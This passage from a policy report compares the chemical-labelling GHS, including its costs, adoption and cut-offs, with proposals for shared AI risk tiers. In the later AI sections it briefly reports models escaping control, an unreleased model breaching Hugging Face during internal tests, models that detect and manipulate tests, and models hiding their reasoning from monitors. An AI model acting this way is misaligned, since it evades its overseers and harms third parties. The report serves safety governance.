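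- A government that adopts a category should not change its cut-offs.
- It should also adopt every more dangerous category in the same class, so that the sequence has no gaps.
- It may merge neighboring subcategories, such as 1A and 1B for carcinogens, but should keep the original numbers in the name.

A government can therefore decide where the acute toxicity scale ends, but it can't remove a category from the middle or change the limits between categories. The EU, for example, adopted Categories 1 to 4 and left out Category 5, but it could not have dropped Category 3 while keeping Category 4, or lowered the limit for Category 3 from 300 to 200.

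At 10% powder, the company's cleaning product is in Category 5, so a country that uses all five categories would require the label "May be harmful if swallowed," while the EU would require no label for acute toxicity. At 40% powder, both would require the Category 4 label, but the transport rules, which use only Categories 1 to 3 for poisons, would not treat the product as toxic cargo. All three sets of rules could still be consistent with the GHS.

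Regulators often choose blocks according to who will use the information. The UN expects workplace regulators to adopt nearly all of the labels and data sheets, and consumer regulators to concentrate on labels. Transport regulators use pictograms but generally not signal words or hazard statements.

Some regulators also lack the authority to use every block. OSHA is responsible for workers, not the environment, so it requires eight of the nine pictograms, all but the environmental one. It also leaves four sections of the safety data sheet, including those on ecology and disposal, to other agencies. A country can also keep its own rules for hazards outside the GHS, as OSHA did for combustible dust.

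Building blocks let governments with different powers and needs share one system, but they also allow two countries that have both adopted the GHS to label the same product differently. The UN presents full harmonization as the eventual goal and encourages regulators in the same sector to choose the same categories worldwide.

### What the GHS leaves to each country

The GHS is a non-binding international agreement, not a formal treaty, according to *Background* from HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator. It affects companies only when a country or a bloc such as the EU puts it into law. *Globally Harmonized System (GHS)*, from CCOHS, Canada's center for occupational health and safety, adds that no global organization enforces it. If a Canadian supplier mislabels the powder, the Canadian authorities deal with it under Canadian law.

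The GHS is also limited to harmonizing how regulators classify chemicals and communicate their hazards. Each country decides what to do with a hazardous chemical. Two countries that both put the powder in Category 3 could set different limits on how much of it workers may breathe, or one could ban it and the other allow it in household products.

A powder is in the same hazard category in a sealed drum as in an open tray, but its risk depends on how people use it. To set an exposure limit, a regulator has to estimate that use and decide how much risk to accept, so the negotiators left those judgments to national authorities.

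Exposure still affects how countries use the system. Medicines, cosmetics and food additives don't need GHS labels when people deliberately take or use them, but the system can cover the workers who make them. An annex to the GHS describes how regulators may base consumer product labels on the likelihood of injury. Sullivan specifies that this option is for chronic effects. A regulator could therefore require a warning about long-term harm on a drum of solvent for a factory but not on a small bottle of the same solvent for occasional home use.

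## What did chemical harmonization cost, and what did it achieve?

American and European regulators forecast that the GHS would eventually be worth its cost, mainly because it would save businesses time and make trade easier. There is much less evidence about what happened afterward, and most countries had not adopted the system by 2019.

### The American forecast

When OSHA rewrote its workplace rules in 2012 to match the GHS, it estimated the cost at $201 million a year and the benefits at $757 million a year. These are averages over 20 years, with future amounts discounted at 7% a year.

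| Item | Forecast amount a year |
|---|---|
| Training workers to use the new labels and data sheets | $95.4 million |
| Managers' time | $59.0 million |
| Printing labels in color, for the red diamonds | $24.1 million |
| Reclassifying chemicals and rewriting labels and data sheets | $22.5 million |
| **Total cost** | **$201 million** |
| Staff time saved by businesses | $507 million |
| Deaths, injuries and illnesses avoided | $250 million |
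| **Total benefit** | **$757 million** |

Training was the largest cost because 44 million workers had to learn the new system, and reclassifying the chemicals was the smallest. After businesses commented on its proposal, OSHA raised its estimate of the training time from 30 minutes per worker to an hour. The total cost was still only about 0.001% of the affected businesses' revenue.

OSHA forecast that the change would prevent 43 deaths, 64 chronic illnesses and 521 other injuries and illnesses a year. It did not get these numbers by observing workplaces that used the GHS. In the 1980s, it had forecast that its original rules on hazard warnings would prevent 4,260 deaths a year, and it now assumed that the GHS would add 1% to that benefit:

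4,260 × 0.01 ≈ 43.

The forecast therefore depends on an older forecast and on a percentage that OSHA chose by judgment. OSHA thought 0.5% to 5% was a reasonable range, which would mean between 21 and 213 deaths prevented. Including the business savings, total benefits would range from about $632 million to $1,757 million a year.

Official statistics recorded 125 chemical-related deaths at work in 2007, so 43 lives saved would be about a third of that total. But those statistics miss most deaths from chronic disease. OSHA cites an estimate by Leigh and colleagues that workplace chemicals caused 46,900 to 73,700 such deaths in 1992, and 43 is less than 0.1% of even the lower figure. If most of the lives saved were people who would have died of chronic disease, nobody could detect the change in national figures.

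The $507 million in business savings also depends heavily on one assumption. Consultants interviewed hazardous materials staff at more than a dozen sites. OSHA then assumed that uniform data sheets would save 15% of the working time of 49,486 logistics staff who handle hazardous chemicals for manufacturers. With 2,000 hours a year at $45.17 an hour, this comes to

49,486 × 2,000 × $45.17 × 0.15 ≈ $671 million a year.

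OSHA multiplied the estimated savings from logistics staff's time by 0.68 because they would not start for four years. That leaves about $456 million, or 90% of total business savings. If the staff saved 5% of their time instead of 15%, total business savings would fall to about $203 million, barely more than the cost of the rule.

Some businesses doubted the forecast. The first myth in *Five myths about OSHA's new hazard communication regulation*, from the trade magazine ISHN, was that employers would save money, although the magazine thought the idea of the rule had merit. A plastics industry association questioned how much safety would improve. OSHA replied that the doubters had not offered alternative figures, which is a weak defense of OSHA's own figures.

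OSHA forecast that its 2024 update to the rule would yield net savings of $29.8 million a year, according to its analysis reproduced in the North Carolina Department of Labor's *Hazard Communication Standard* (2025). The savings come from two relaxed labeling rules, one for containers already released for shipment and one for containers of 3 milliliters or less. OSHA counted the work of matching a newer edition of the GHS, such as reclassifying aerosols and flammable gases, as a cost. It expected "modest improvements in worker health and safety" but could not quantify them.

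### The European forecast

The EU already had a detailed system that worked well enough, so the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2007) expected no overall change in protection of health or the environment. Some chemicals would move to a more serious category and others to a less serious one. (OSHA similarly found that, for acute toxicity, its new rule covered more single substances but potentially fewer mixtures.) The economic case in Europe therefore depended on trade.

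Consultants estimated that the GHS would add €0.63 to every €1,000 of chemical exports, or €63 million a year on exports of about €100 billion. The European Commission printed this as "€6¼ million", apparently because of a misplaced decimal point. An annex gives a lower figure of €38 million a year, the exports the EU would lose if it never adopted the system. Both figures are less than 0.1% of exports, and the consultants thought the effect could be 50% larger or smaller.

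Companies have to spend money to produce extra exports, so only part of the exports' value is a gain. The Commission used a rule of thumb that the total benefit from trade, including imports, equals 60% of the extra exports. The annex values 30 years of extra exports at €549 million, so the benefit would be about €330 million. Companies' one-off costs would be €391 million if the EU switched as quickly as its trading partners.

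On these figures, the trade benefits would not repay the costs within 30 years. The comparison leaves out what companies would save on duplicate paperwork, which most of the companies interviewed could not estimate because their accounts don't list it separately. The Commission concluded only that the GHS seemed worthwhile "in the very long term."

### How long should a transition last?

Companies need to classify single substances before mixtures, because a mixture's classification depends on its ingredients. The European Commission compared several timetables, with costs in millions of euros.

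| Years for substances, then for mixtures | Companies' direct costs | Lost trade benefits | Classifying mixtures too early | Running two systems at once | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 + 2 | 391 | 0 | 100 | 53 | 544 |
| 3 + 4 | 358 | 18 | 44 | 106 | 526 |
| 3 + 5 | 342 | 27 | 25 | 132 | 526 |
| 6 + 5 | 276 | 80 | 0 | 212 | 568 |

A longer transition would lower direct costs because companies could combine the work with reviews that REACH, another new EU chemicals law, already required. But companies would spend longer maintaining two sets of classifications, and customers might see different labels on identical products.

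The Commission proposed four and a half years for mixtures. Its figures are only weak support for that choice, since the highest total cost is just 8% above the lowest and the costs of early classification and of running two systems were rough guesses. The figures suggest that neither a rushed change nor a very slow one would save much money. The Commission rejected a 17-year option, partly because such a long overlap would damage the new system's credibility.

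The final EU law gave companies until June 2015 to relabel mixtures, almost 12 years after the UN endorsed the GHS. OSHA planned a transition of about four years, ending at around the same time.

### Did injuries fall or trade grow?

Chemical injuries in the United States were already falling before the country adopted the GHS. According to OSHA, acute injuries and illnesses from chemicals fell by 42% between 1992 and 2007. Workplaces may have become safer in general, so a fair test must compare chemical injuries with other kinds.

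Oleinick's *The Association of the Original OSHA Chemical Hazard Communication Standard with Reductions* made that comparison for 1992 to 2009. OSHA had predicted that its original rules would reduce the rate of acute chemical injuries that made workers miss at least a day of work by 20% over 20 years. Oleinick looked for changes in the trends for chemical injuries and for all other injuries, in manufacturing and in other industries. This is a sensible way to test whether mandatory warnings help, but it can't show whether harmonized warnings help more, because the data end three years before OSHA adopted the GHS.

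In its comments on the 2012 rule, a styrene industry group suggested another test. It argued that OSHA should look at European injury rates, because the EU had used much the same system as the GHS for 40 years. OSHA declined, replying that the European criteria and labels differed from the GHS, and that the EU and the US counted injuries differently and had different safety rules in other areas. These are good reasons, but they would also make it hard to compare countries after they adopted the GHS, and the estimate of 43 lives saved a year is still only a forecast.

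The trade gains are also forecasts. The European Commission considered trade flows the best indicator of whether the GHS had worked, but warned that analysts would need to separate its effect on trade from those of REACH and the business cycle.

Evidence on costs is somewhat better in Europe. The European Commission's *REFIT Scoreboard* reports that EU laws of all kinds cost chemical companies about 2% of their turnover. Chemicals legislation, including REACH and the CLP Regulation, accounted for 30% of that, or about 0.6% of turnover. The CLP Regulation puts the GHS into EU law, so the GHS is responsible for only part of the 0.6%. The figures appear to come from a study that the Commission describes as based on 31 typical companies, with a survey of 90 more as a check.

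### Do people understand the labels?

Studies that OSHA reviewed found that, before harmonization, American workers did not understand about a third of the safety information on data sheets. Other studies found that a standard format helped, and that signal words and pictograms made warnings easier to understand and remember. This is reasonable evidence for a uniform design, though people still have to learn what the symbols mean.

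In August 2022, researchers tested whether 68 cleaners at four hospitals in Tehran understood 11 GHS warning signs, as *Safety culture and perception of warning signs of chemical hazards* reports. Only two signs met an American standard for safety symbols, under which at least 85% of people should understand a sign. The table shows nine of the 11 signs.

| Sign | Cleaners who understood it |
|---|---|
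| Flammable | 88% |
| Harmful to the environment | 88% |
| Toxic | 78% |
| Corrosive | 78% |
| Explosive | 71% |
| Health risk | 68% |
| Oxidizing | 51% |
| Gas under pressure | 38% |
| Skin irritant | 25% |

A South African study had similar results. According to *Review of the Literature on Determinants of Chemical Hazard Information Recall*, more than half of the workers understood only three of 12 symbols. They understood the skull and crossbones best, at 81%, followed by the symbols for flammable and explosive substances.

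Workers seem to understand the familiar pictures of flames and skulls fairly well, but not the more abstract ones. These results don't show that harmonization failed, since the same workers might have understood older labels even less. The review suggests that too little training may explain some of the poor results in South Africa. If so, a country that adopts the labels but skips the training, the largest item in OSHA's budget, may lose much of the benefit.

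### Are the data sheets and classifications reliable?

A standard format makes information easier to find but does not make it correct. *NanoSafe III*, a guide to safety in small laboratories, cites an audit that Eastlake and colleagues conducted after the 2012 rule. They used four criteria to score 67 data sheets for commercial nanomaterials, which consist of extremely small particles, and found 36% of the sheets unreliable and another 36% only partly reliable.

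Nanomaterials are a difficult case. Suppliers often copy the data for the ordinary form of a material, even though tiny particles can behave differently. The results for common solvents might be much better, so the audit is weak evidence about data sheets in general.

Official classification lists also differ in which chemicals they include. *Leveraging heterogeneous data from GHS toxicity annotations, molecular and protein target descriptors* compared several lists and found that most pairs shared less than 60% of their substances. The EU and Australian lists were almost identical, but only because Australia uses the EU's list as a source.

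This comparison measures which chemicals the lists cover. It does not measure whether two lists put the same chemical in the same category, or how often two suppliers classify the same chemical differently. A company that sells a chemical in several countries may find an official classification in one and have to work out its own in another.

### How far has the GHS spread?

In 2002, governments set a goal of having the system fully in operation by 2008. In April 2017, the UN's 193 members stood as follows.

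| Status in national law | Countries | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fully adopted | 50 | 26% |
| Partly adopted | 15 | 8% |
| Not adopted | 128 | 66% |

The 28 countries then in the EU made up more than half of the full adopters. Most of the partial adopters, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Australia, applied the GHS to industrial workplaces but not to consumer products or farming. Two years later, the chemical industry's international association (ICCA) still counted more than 120 countries without the GHS (*Synthesis of GHS Cost Benefit Papers*, 2019).

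The GHS has more commercial reach than these numbers suggest, because the adopters include most of the largest chemical markets. Its practical effect may be smaller, since a country can pass a law without enforcing it, and some countries have adopted the GHS only as a voluntary standard.

Harmonization is incomplete even within the United States. According to the North Carolina Department of Labor's copy of the rule, OSHA was the only federal agency to have implemented the GHS as of 2024, although the consumer products agency used parts of it. The poisonous powder from the earlier example could therefore still need one warning in a factory and a different one when sold as a pesticide.

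Countries also use different editions. OSHA followed the third edition from 2012 until 2024, when it moved mainly to the seventh, which the UN had published in 2017. By September 2025, the UN had published four editions after the seventh. Beveridge & Diamond's *OSHA Updates Hazard Communication Standard* lists staged deadlines for companies from January 2026 to January 2028.

A manufacturer can't solve this problem by adopting the newest edition on its own. Where the third and seventh editions had different criteria, American law required the third edition's until OSHA changed its rule. The new rule is based on the seventh edition, but IHMM, a professional body for people who work with hazardous materials, notes that OSHA also took some concepts from the eighth.

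Other differences are deliberate. The EU left out Category 5 for acute toxicity after the European Commission found no evidence that the benefits of including it would exceed the costs. In a public consultation, 59% of respondents agreed with adding no extra categories, and 36% preferred another approach.

In 2023, the EU added hazard classes that are not in the UN system. These cover chemicals that disrupt hormones, and chemicals that last a long time in the environment and either build up in living things or spread easily through water. The new classes may improve protection in Europe, but a product can now need a warning there that the UN system does not include.

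### Small firms and poorer countries

A small company has to buy software and train staff even if it sells only a few products. The European Commission estimated that these overheads made up 35% to 45% of companies' total direct costs and were relatively heavy for small suppliers. Small firms that make mixtures also have to wait for information from their suppliers, which was one reason mixtures had a longer transition.

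The cost can also vary between industries. OSHA estimated the average cost at about 0.011% of profits, but at 4.3% for makers of chlorine and alkalis, which had low profit margins and many labels to print.

Many small firms avoided exporting because each country had different rules, so they could also gain from the GHS. OSHA considered letting small firms choose between the old and new systems. Commenters firmly rejected this, and OSHA agreed that mixed labels would prolong the confusion the rule was meant to end. Much of the benefit goes to people who didn't pay for the label, such as a customer's workers and the firefighters who attend a spill, so a small supplier has little commercial reason to switch early.

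For poorer countries, the main obstacle is often the government's limited capacity to write and enforce the rules. In 2017, countries with more effective governments were more likely to have adopted the GHS. Barbados approved a detailed plan in 2013 but carried out little of it because of political delays and a shortage of staff and money. Zambia was one of only two African countries to have put the system fully into law, after years of support from donors and UN agencies.

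Belonging to a trade bloc can also help countries adopt the GHS. Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Kyrgyzstan agreed to introduce it through joint legislation in the Eurasian Economic Union. Wealth alone does not ensure adoption. The United Arab Emirates, for example, had not adopted the GHS by 2017.

### Should a warning depend on exposure?

A hazard label doesn't reflect exposure, so it can alarm people about a danger they will rarely encounter, or make two products look equally risky when workers are exposed to only one of them.

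OSHA's reply, included in the North Carolina Department of Labor's document, goes back to its original 1983 rule. For most health rules, OSHA must show that workers face a significant risk at a certain level of exposure, but for hazard information it made one general finding instead. About 25 million American workers were potentially exposed to at least one of 8,000 hazardous chemicals, and such exposure had probably caused more than 174,000 illnesses in 1977 and 1978. A federal appeals court accepted this approach and held that "inadequate communication is itself a hazard."

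The practical reason behind the legal argument is that employers need to know about a hazard before they can design work that keeps exposure low, and the supplier usually doesn't know how each customer will use the product. EU rules require some suppliers to send descriptions of safe use with their data sheets. *Comparison between Communicated and Calculated Exposure Estimates Obtained through Three Modeling Tools* found that the descriptions sometimes didn't match actual working conditions, and that small customers often lacked the resources to check them.

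This reply works well for a label that only informs people. It is less convincing when a classification also triggers other legal duties, as it does under several EU laws, because those laws can then restrict a chemical even where exposure is very low. The European Commission concluded that adopting the GHS would have little effect on those laws as long as legislators adjusted their references to the old categories. Half of the respondents to its consultation agreed, and a third did not.

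## Does the chemical experience support common AI tiers now?

Experience with chemicals supports some parts of a common system for AI, especially agreeing on how to classify models before agreeing on what to do about them. It is less useful for setting fixed cut-offs. A poison's lethal dose stays much the same for decades, while a model's test score can depend on its computing budget and the software around it. The chemical experience also has little bearing on the main argument for acting soon, which is about competition between developers.

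### The case for a common floor now

Suppose Larch starts its safeguards at ten points of uplift and Alder at thirty, each on its own test. Both can tell governments that they have a safety framework with thresholds. Larch's safeguards cost money and turn away some customers, and nobody outside can show that Alder's threshold is looser, so Larch has a reason to raise its own toward thirty. Anterola and colleagues call this a race to the bottom and attribute it to thresholds that outsiders can't compare or audit. If both companies used the same test and were expected to start safeguards at fifteen points or lower, Alder would have to tighten its threshold or openly refuse, and Larch could keep its threshold at ten.

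Outsiders also can't see much of how a company applies its thresholds. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal group recommends safeguards, but the company's leaders can reject its advice, and a board committee oversees those leaders. A competitor that wanted to match OpenAI's caution would have to guess how their discussions went.

The large developers describe the problem in their own policies. Anthropic calls it "a collective action problem", because the total risk depends on what several developers do. If one developer paused to add safeguards and others carried on, those with the weakest protections "would set the pace". Google writes in version 3.1 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) that its safeguards would protect society "only if all relevant organizations provide similar levels of protection." Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI takes other developers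 into account through the concept of "marginal risk".

Marginal risk is the danger a model adds to what other models already make possible. Google considers it when deciding whether the risk left after safeguards is acceptable. If other public models are similarly capable and have few safeguards, Google treats the risk added by its own release as likely to be low. That is reasonable for a single release, but if companies cite each other's models, none of them may count the harm. Alder could excuse a release because Larch is about to launch an equally capable model, and Larch could then excuse its own by pointing to Alder's. A floor with a fixed baseline would apply to both companies.

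Anthropic has put some checks on this kind of reasoning, though they bind only Anthropic. If marginal risk plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the risk report. The report must also compare competitors' models and safeguards with Anthropic's.

There is less evidence that the race has already begun. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic wrote that the situation it feared, with one developer pausing while careless ones moved ahead, "has not yet arisen". It still cited that prospect when it gave up its unconditional promise to keep its own models' risk acceptable. Yet competition did not always decide what the company did. It withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April and paused general releases of new advanced models in November, though no common rule required either.

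By autumn 2026, OpenAI was asking for common rules as well. Its *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, from September, calls for common measurements and incident reporting "for better collective action". *People must remain in control of the future*, from November 30, proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. A third OpenAI proposal, *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, recommends "consensus safeguards today" and stronger rules as capabilities grow. Such statements are easy to make, and a company may favor standards it already meets. But these proposals weaken the objection that the developers would refuse to take part.

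### The Oxford proposal

Caputo and colleagues, who wrote up the 2025 Oxford meeting, proposed going beyond a minimum and working toward a "gold standard" for risk tiers, based where possible on the likelihood and severity of harm. In their example, an 85% chance of minor harm and a 1% chance of serious harm might both be acceptable, while a 95% chance of minor harm and a 5% chance of serious harm might not.

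They preferred numbers partly because an estimate of harm shows how much risk people are accepting and whether a safeguard makes an attack less likely or less damaging.

Numbers also make it possible to add up the risk from several companies. If five developers each accept a 1% chance of causing a disaster in a given year, and their risks are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is

1 − 0.99⁵ ≈ 4.9%.

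Each company might defend its own 1%, but nobody would have decided that the combined 4.9% was acceptable. Caputo and colleagues wanted governments and the public to decide how much total risk is acceptable.

They thought cyberattacks were the best place to start. People already report many attacks, and AI will probably cause small harms to weak systems before it causes large ones to strong systems, so analysts would have a chance to correct their estimates. They recommended scenarios for loss of control, because the range of outcomes is too wide for useful numbers. The full scenario defines the top tier, and a partial version defines a lower one. For example, the top tier might require that a model escape its developer's computers and keep running elsewhere, while a lower tier might require only that it get past one barrier in a test. The lower tiers would have to trigger most of the safeguards,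 since it would be too late to act once the full scenario had happened.

Capability tiers were their last resort, for risks that neither numbers nor scenarios could handle. Most companies start there.

Caputo and colleagues conceded that the science was too immature to identify the best scale. They argued for starting anyway, because even an imperfect system might prevent serious harm, and because drafting a standard would reveal what research was missing. Anterola and colleagues' attempt a year later supports the second reason. They could not calculate a threshold for biological weapons, but they could specify the evidence needed to set one.

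The Oxford group modeled its plan on nuclear power and aviation, where engineers estimate the probability of an accident. Chemical regulators attempted something easier, since they let each country judge exposure and acceptable risk. Their agreement on the GHS is therefore weak evidence that the Oxford plan would work. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, acknowledges that it is hard to argue for an AI model's safety as rigorously as engineers do in those two industries, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

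### The case for waiting

The developers are unsure of their own measurements. Anthropic writes that it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold, and Google says its assessments will often be partly subjective. When Anthropic reviewed the first year of its policy in 2024, it found that some of its tests had left out basic ways of drawing out a model's abilities, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Anthropic thought it probably hadn't missed much. But if the industry had based a common cut-off on scores like those, a developer with better testing methods could have crossed it with a less dangerous model.

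An early standard might also have measured the wrong thing. Anthropic downgraded its 2023 threshold for models that could copy themselves because it decided that the level of this ability it had first considered did not require ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic could correct its own policy with a board vote, but if a dozen companies had adopted the 2023 version as a standard, they would all have had to agree on the correction.

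The companies are still revising their scales. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. In April 2026, version 3.1 of Google's framework added "tracked capability levels" below its critical ones, for significant risks from weapons of mass destruction and from AI research, so a crosswalk based on version 3.0 would have no row for them. According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting its framework after one of its unreleased models breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and as another approached OpenAI's top cyber tier.

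Variety can also help companies learn. Bengio and colleagues note that differences between frameworks make standards harder to write but may reveal which approaches work best. Anthropic's policy promises a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at a similar cost, though Anthropic would not necessarily delay a release to do so.

But this argument for variety holds only if people can compare the results. If Larch and Alder use different thresholds and different tests, and neither suffers an attack, nobody learns which threshold was better. Bengio and colleagues mention an Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development study of 20 organizations, which found that few disclosed their full methods. The value of experiments is therefore a good reason to delay common thresholds, but also a reason to adopt common tests soon.

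A common minimum can also become the most that anyone does. New York gave up its ban on some risky releases when it aligned its law with California's. Companies might also weaken their own rules, since Larch would find it harder to justify a costly threshold of ten once regulators had accepted fifteen. Google's framework already allows the company to judge its security adequate if it matches what others apply to similar models. If every company met the same minimum, Google could meet this condition by doing only that.

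But without a minimum standard, some companies may do even less. Bengio and colleagues cite research showing that AI companies kept earlier voluntary commitments unevenly. The companies did worst at protecting model weights, a costly precaution that competition discourages.

### What carries over from chemicals

The most useful precedent from chemical regulation is that it separates classification from its consequences, so two countries can agree on a powder's category without agreeing on whether to ban it. Similarly, OpenAI and Anthropic could agree in April 2026 that both their models had completed the UK institute's simulated attack, even though they made different decisions about release. They might never have agreed on a test if they had first needed to agree on release rules.

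However, a shared classification does less for AI than for chemicals. A warning label helps a worker even if the law requires nothing else, because the worker can put on gloves. People can't protect themselves from a hacking model by learning its tier. Most of the benefit depends on what the developer does after the model is classified, so a classification that imposes no duties would inform regulators and competitors but would not by itself stop a race between developers.

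The GHS also grades each of a chemical's hazards separately instead of giving the chemical one overall grade. AI needs at least as much separation, even within one domain, because a single cyber grade would hide differences between cyber skills. For example, Anterola and colleagues cite an outside analysis that placed Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend at building exploits, though its advantage at finding flaws on a fixed budget was less clear.

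Partial adoption carries over from chemicals to AI, with one serious limitation. Under the building-block approach, companies could adopt a cyber floor now and add biology when there is a test for it. A gap like the missing cyber threshold in Anthropic's main policy would be easy to see. If companies that adopted a category also had to adopt the more dangerous ones, they could not choose only the tiers with light duties.

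But a country that doesn't adopt GHS labels mostly endangers people who handle chemicals there, while an AI developer that stays out of an agreement on common tiers can endanger people anywhere, particularly if it publishes its weights. In November 2025, Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best models with published weights were less than a year behind the leading closed ones. If that gap persists and the developers of the open-weight models stay out of the agreement, a common floor might delay wide access to a dangerous ability by only a few months.

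That delay could still be useful. OpenAI describes the present as a brief "defender's window", in which people who protect computer systems have an advantage. A floor adopted during that period could give them longer to fix flaws. But the GHS criteria took 12 years to develop. If talks had started when Anthropic published its first framework in 2023, at that pace they would end in 2035.

Chemical regulators also agreed in advance that harmonization must not reduce protection, and the EU later added hazard classes of its own. This is some evidence that a common minimum doesn't have to stop anyone from exceeding it. But the evidence comes from governments, which don't lose customers to each other as companies do. The rule also didn't prevent every loss of protection, since American workplace labels for some moderately poisonous substances changed from "toxic" to "harmful". An AI agreement would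 need a similar promise, and someone would have to check each revised framework against the version it replaced.

### A property that changes between tests

Laboratories can get somewhat different LD50s for the same powder, but they are all testing the same substance. An AI developer would have to hold many more conditions constant before two results were comparable.

| Question | Poison taken by mouth | AI model |
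|---|---|---|
| What does a test measure? | The dose that kills half the animals | How well the model does a task, or how much it helps a person |
| What else affects the result? | Mainly the species and the laboratory's method | Computing budget, tools, supporting software and number of attempts |
| Can the danger grow after classification? | Rarely, unless someone changes the product | Yes, if users find better tools or a way around the safeguards |
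| How long does a test stay useful? | Usually decades | Sometimes less than two years |
| Can the test itself alter the subject's behavior? | No, for a chemical | Yes, if the model recognizes the test |

The computing budget used in a test can by itself decide a model's tier. Anterola and colleagues report that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance on the simulated network by up to 59%. A gain of that size would take a model that completed 12 of the 32 steps to about 19. If a tier began at 15 steps, two laboratories using these different budgets would place the same model in different tiers.

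Old AI test results are also harder to reuse than the chemical data that the GHS negotiators accepted from earlier systems. GPT-4o's published score on the simulated network, an average of 1.7 steps, comes from runs with 10 million tokens, while newer models' scores come from runs with 100 million. The difference in scores therefore reflects both better models and larger token budgets.

Scores also depend on the supporting software and the choice of tasks. GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a benchmark of real software flaws, but OpenAI used only part of the benchmark and ran it with its own software. The best published result on all 1,507 flaws was about 20%. Some of this difference may come from the models, but a threshold of "50% on CyberGym" would mean little unless it specified the exact setup. Similarly, OpenAI considers Astra Critical when the model has "the right tools and access".

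AI tests also become outdated. The best November 2025 model listed by Anterola and colleagues completed 11 steps of the simulated network on average. By April 2026, the leading models averaged twice as many. Cybench, introduced in 2024, could no longer distinguish between the best models by July 2026. If an AI scale changed as slowly as American chemical law, which stayed on the third edition of the GHS for 12 years, it would often depend on a test that every leading model passed.

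One way around this is to keep the description of the danger fixed and replace the test. The GHS offers a precedent because it doesn't tie its health hazard categories to one particular test. An AI tier could begin at "takes over a weakly defended company network without human help", with the UK institute's network as the current test. Before replacing that test, testers would run the old and new tests on the same models and set the new cut-off so that those models stayed in the same tiers. This is easier for AI than for chemicals, because repeating a test on several models takes computing time rather than a new group of animals.

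A model that performs differently because it recognizes a test would be harder to deal with. Anthropic warns that AI may increasingly be able to "detect and manipulate testing." Testers can look for signs of this in a model's written reasoning, but in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that models increasingly solve hard problems without writing out their reasoning. If a model could manipulate a test, a low score would be weak evidence that it belonged in a low tier, though a high score would still show that it had the ability.

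Chemical regulators were also classifying substances that already existed, so toxicologists could check a proposed cut-off against decades of data and see which substances would change tier. AI companies have to set their upper tiers for models that nobody has built. Anthropic, for example, describes its policy as an attempt to deal with risks that don't exist when the company writes it. AI companies can therefore expect to get more of their upper tiers wrong.

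### Fewer companies and fewer laws to change

AI has practical advantages over the chemical industry here. It has few developers, and teaching a few dozen testers to run the same evaluation would cost far less than teaching 44 million American workers to read new chemical labels.

The small number of developers also reduces the savings in staff time, which made up most of the benefit OSHA forecast for the GHS. AI developers do duplicate some work. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, for example, covers the company's legal duties, while its Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. But merging the paperwork of a dozen companies would save little compared with the chemical case, so the main reason for common AI tiers would have to be that they make people safer.

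The chemical evidence is weakest on whether harmonization prevents a race to the bottom. Nobody has shown that harmonized labels reduced injuries, and the regulators' forecasts did not assume that harmonization would stop manufacturers from competing to be less careful. Anyone who supports a common AI floor for that reason needs evidence from AI or from other industries.

The other advantage is that AI has little settled law to undo. All the major chemical systems had to change to fit the GHS, but a common capability threshold for AI could fill a gap in the law without replacing an existing number.

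This advantage may shrink. California's law already gives some legal force to the thresholds that large developers publish. As companies design tests, hire staff and keep compliance records for these thresholds, switching to shared ones will become more expensive. That is a reason to settle definitions and test conditions early, even if the cut-offs come later.

On balance, the comparison supports a limited start. Companies could use the same definitions, run at least one cyber test under identical conditions and publish the results alongside their own tiers. The simulated network could serve as a provisional cyber floor, because several companies' models have already been tested on it. Anterola and colleagues think such a floor can be verified now but not yet enforced. The case for fixed common cut-offs is weaker for biology, which lacks a suitable test, and for AI research, where real acceleration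 has not reached the proposed floor.

### What would strengthen each case

Several future observations would be more informative than further comparison with chemicals.

| What to watch | Would favor common tiers now | Would favor waiting |
|---|---|---|
| Independent laboratories test the same model | They put it in the same tier | They put it in different tiers |
| A company loosens a safeguard | It cites a rival's weaker safeguards | It cites new evidence that the danger is smaller |
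| Testers replace an outdated test | Most models keep their tiers | Many models change tiers |
| Companies adopt a common floor | Those with stricter thresholds keep them | They relax them to the floor |
| A serious incident occurs | Existing tiers covered the danger, but companies applied them differently | No company had a tier for the danger |

Some of this evidence could arrive soon. As of July 2026, no independent group had replicated the UK institute's results on the simulated network. A single replication with the same models and token limit would show whether the proposed cyber floor is reliable. Anthropic's risk reports should show whether the company has started justifying releases by citing its competitors. A few such cases would be much better evidence of a race than the warnings in company policies.

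The Hugging Face breach is harder to place in the table. OpenAI already had tiers for hacking ability, so the danger was not new. But the models broke out during internal tests, while running with reduced safeguards, and many duties in company frameworks apply only before a public release. The incident suggests that companies may need to agree on when a tier's safeguards take effect, as well as on the tier's threshold.

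OpenAI's rewrite of its framework could also change what needs to be harmonized. If the new version keeps thresholds and describes tests that other companies can run, a common floor will be easier to write. If OpenAI relies mainly on safety cases, as Anthropic now does for future models, the two companies will have fewer cut-offs to match, but they will need to agree on how strong an argument for safety has to be. Chemical regulators did not have to settle that question to classify a powder as Category 3.

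## Who could set a common AI scale, and how would laws use it?

No organization can yet set a risk scale that every major AI developer has to use. By December 2026, companies, members of the US Congress, standards committees and groups of governments had suggested ways to create one. Their plans differ in who would write the scale, who would test models against it, who would enforce the duties tied to it and how it would change as models improve.

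At present, each company does most of this itself. Another organization could take over the whole job, or several could share it. RAND reviewed seven American security regimes in industries such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and found both federal agencies and industry consortia overseeing them. An industry-written scale would therefore not be unusual, but it would be hard to get an unwilling company to follow it.

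### What the industry has proposed

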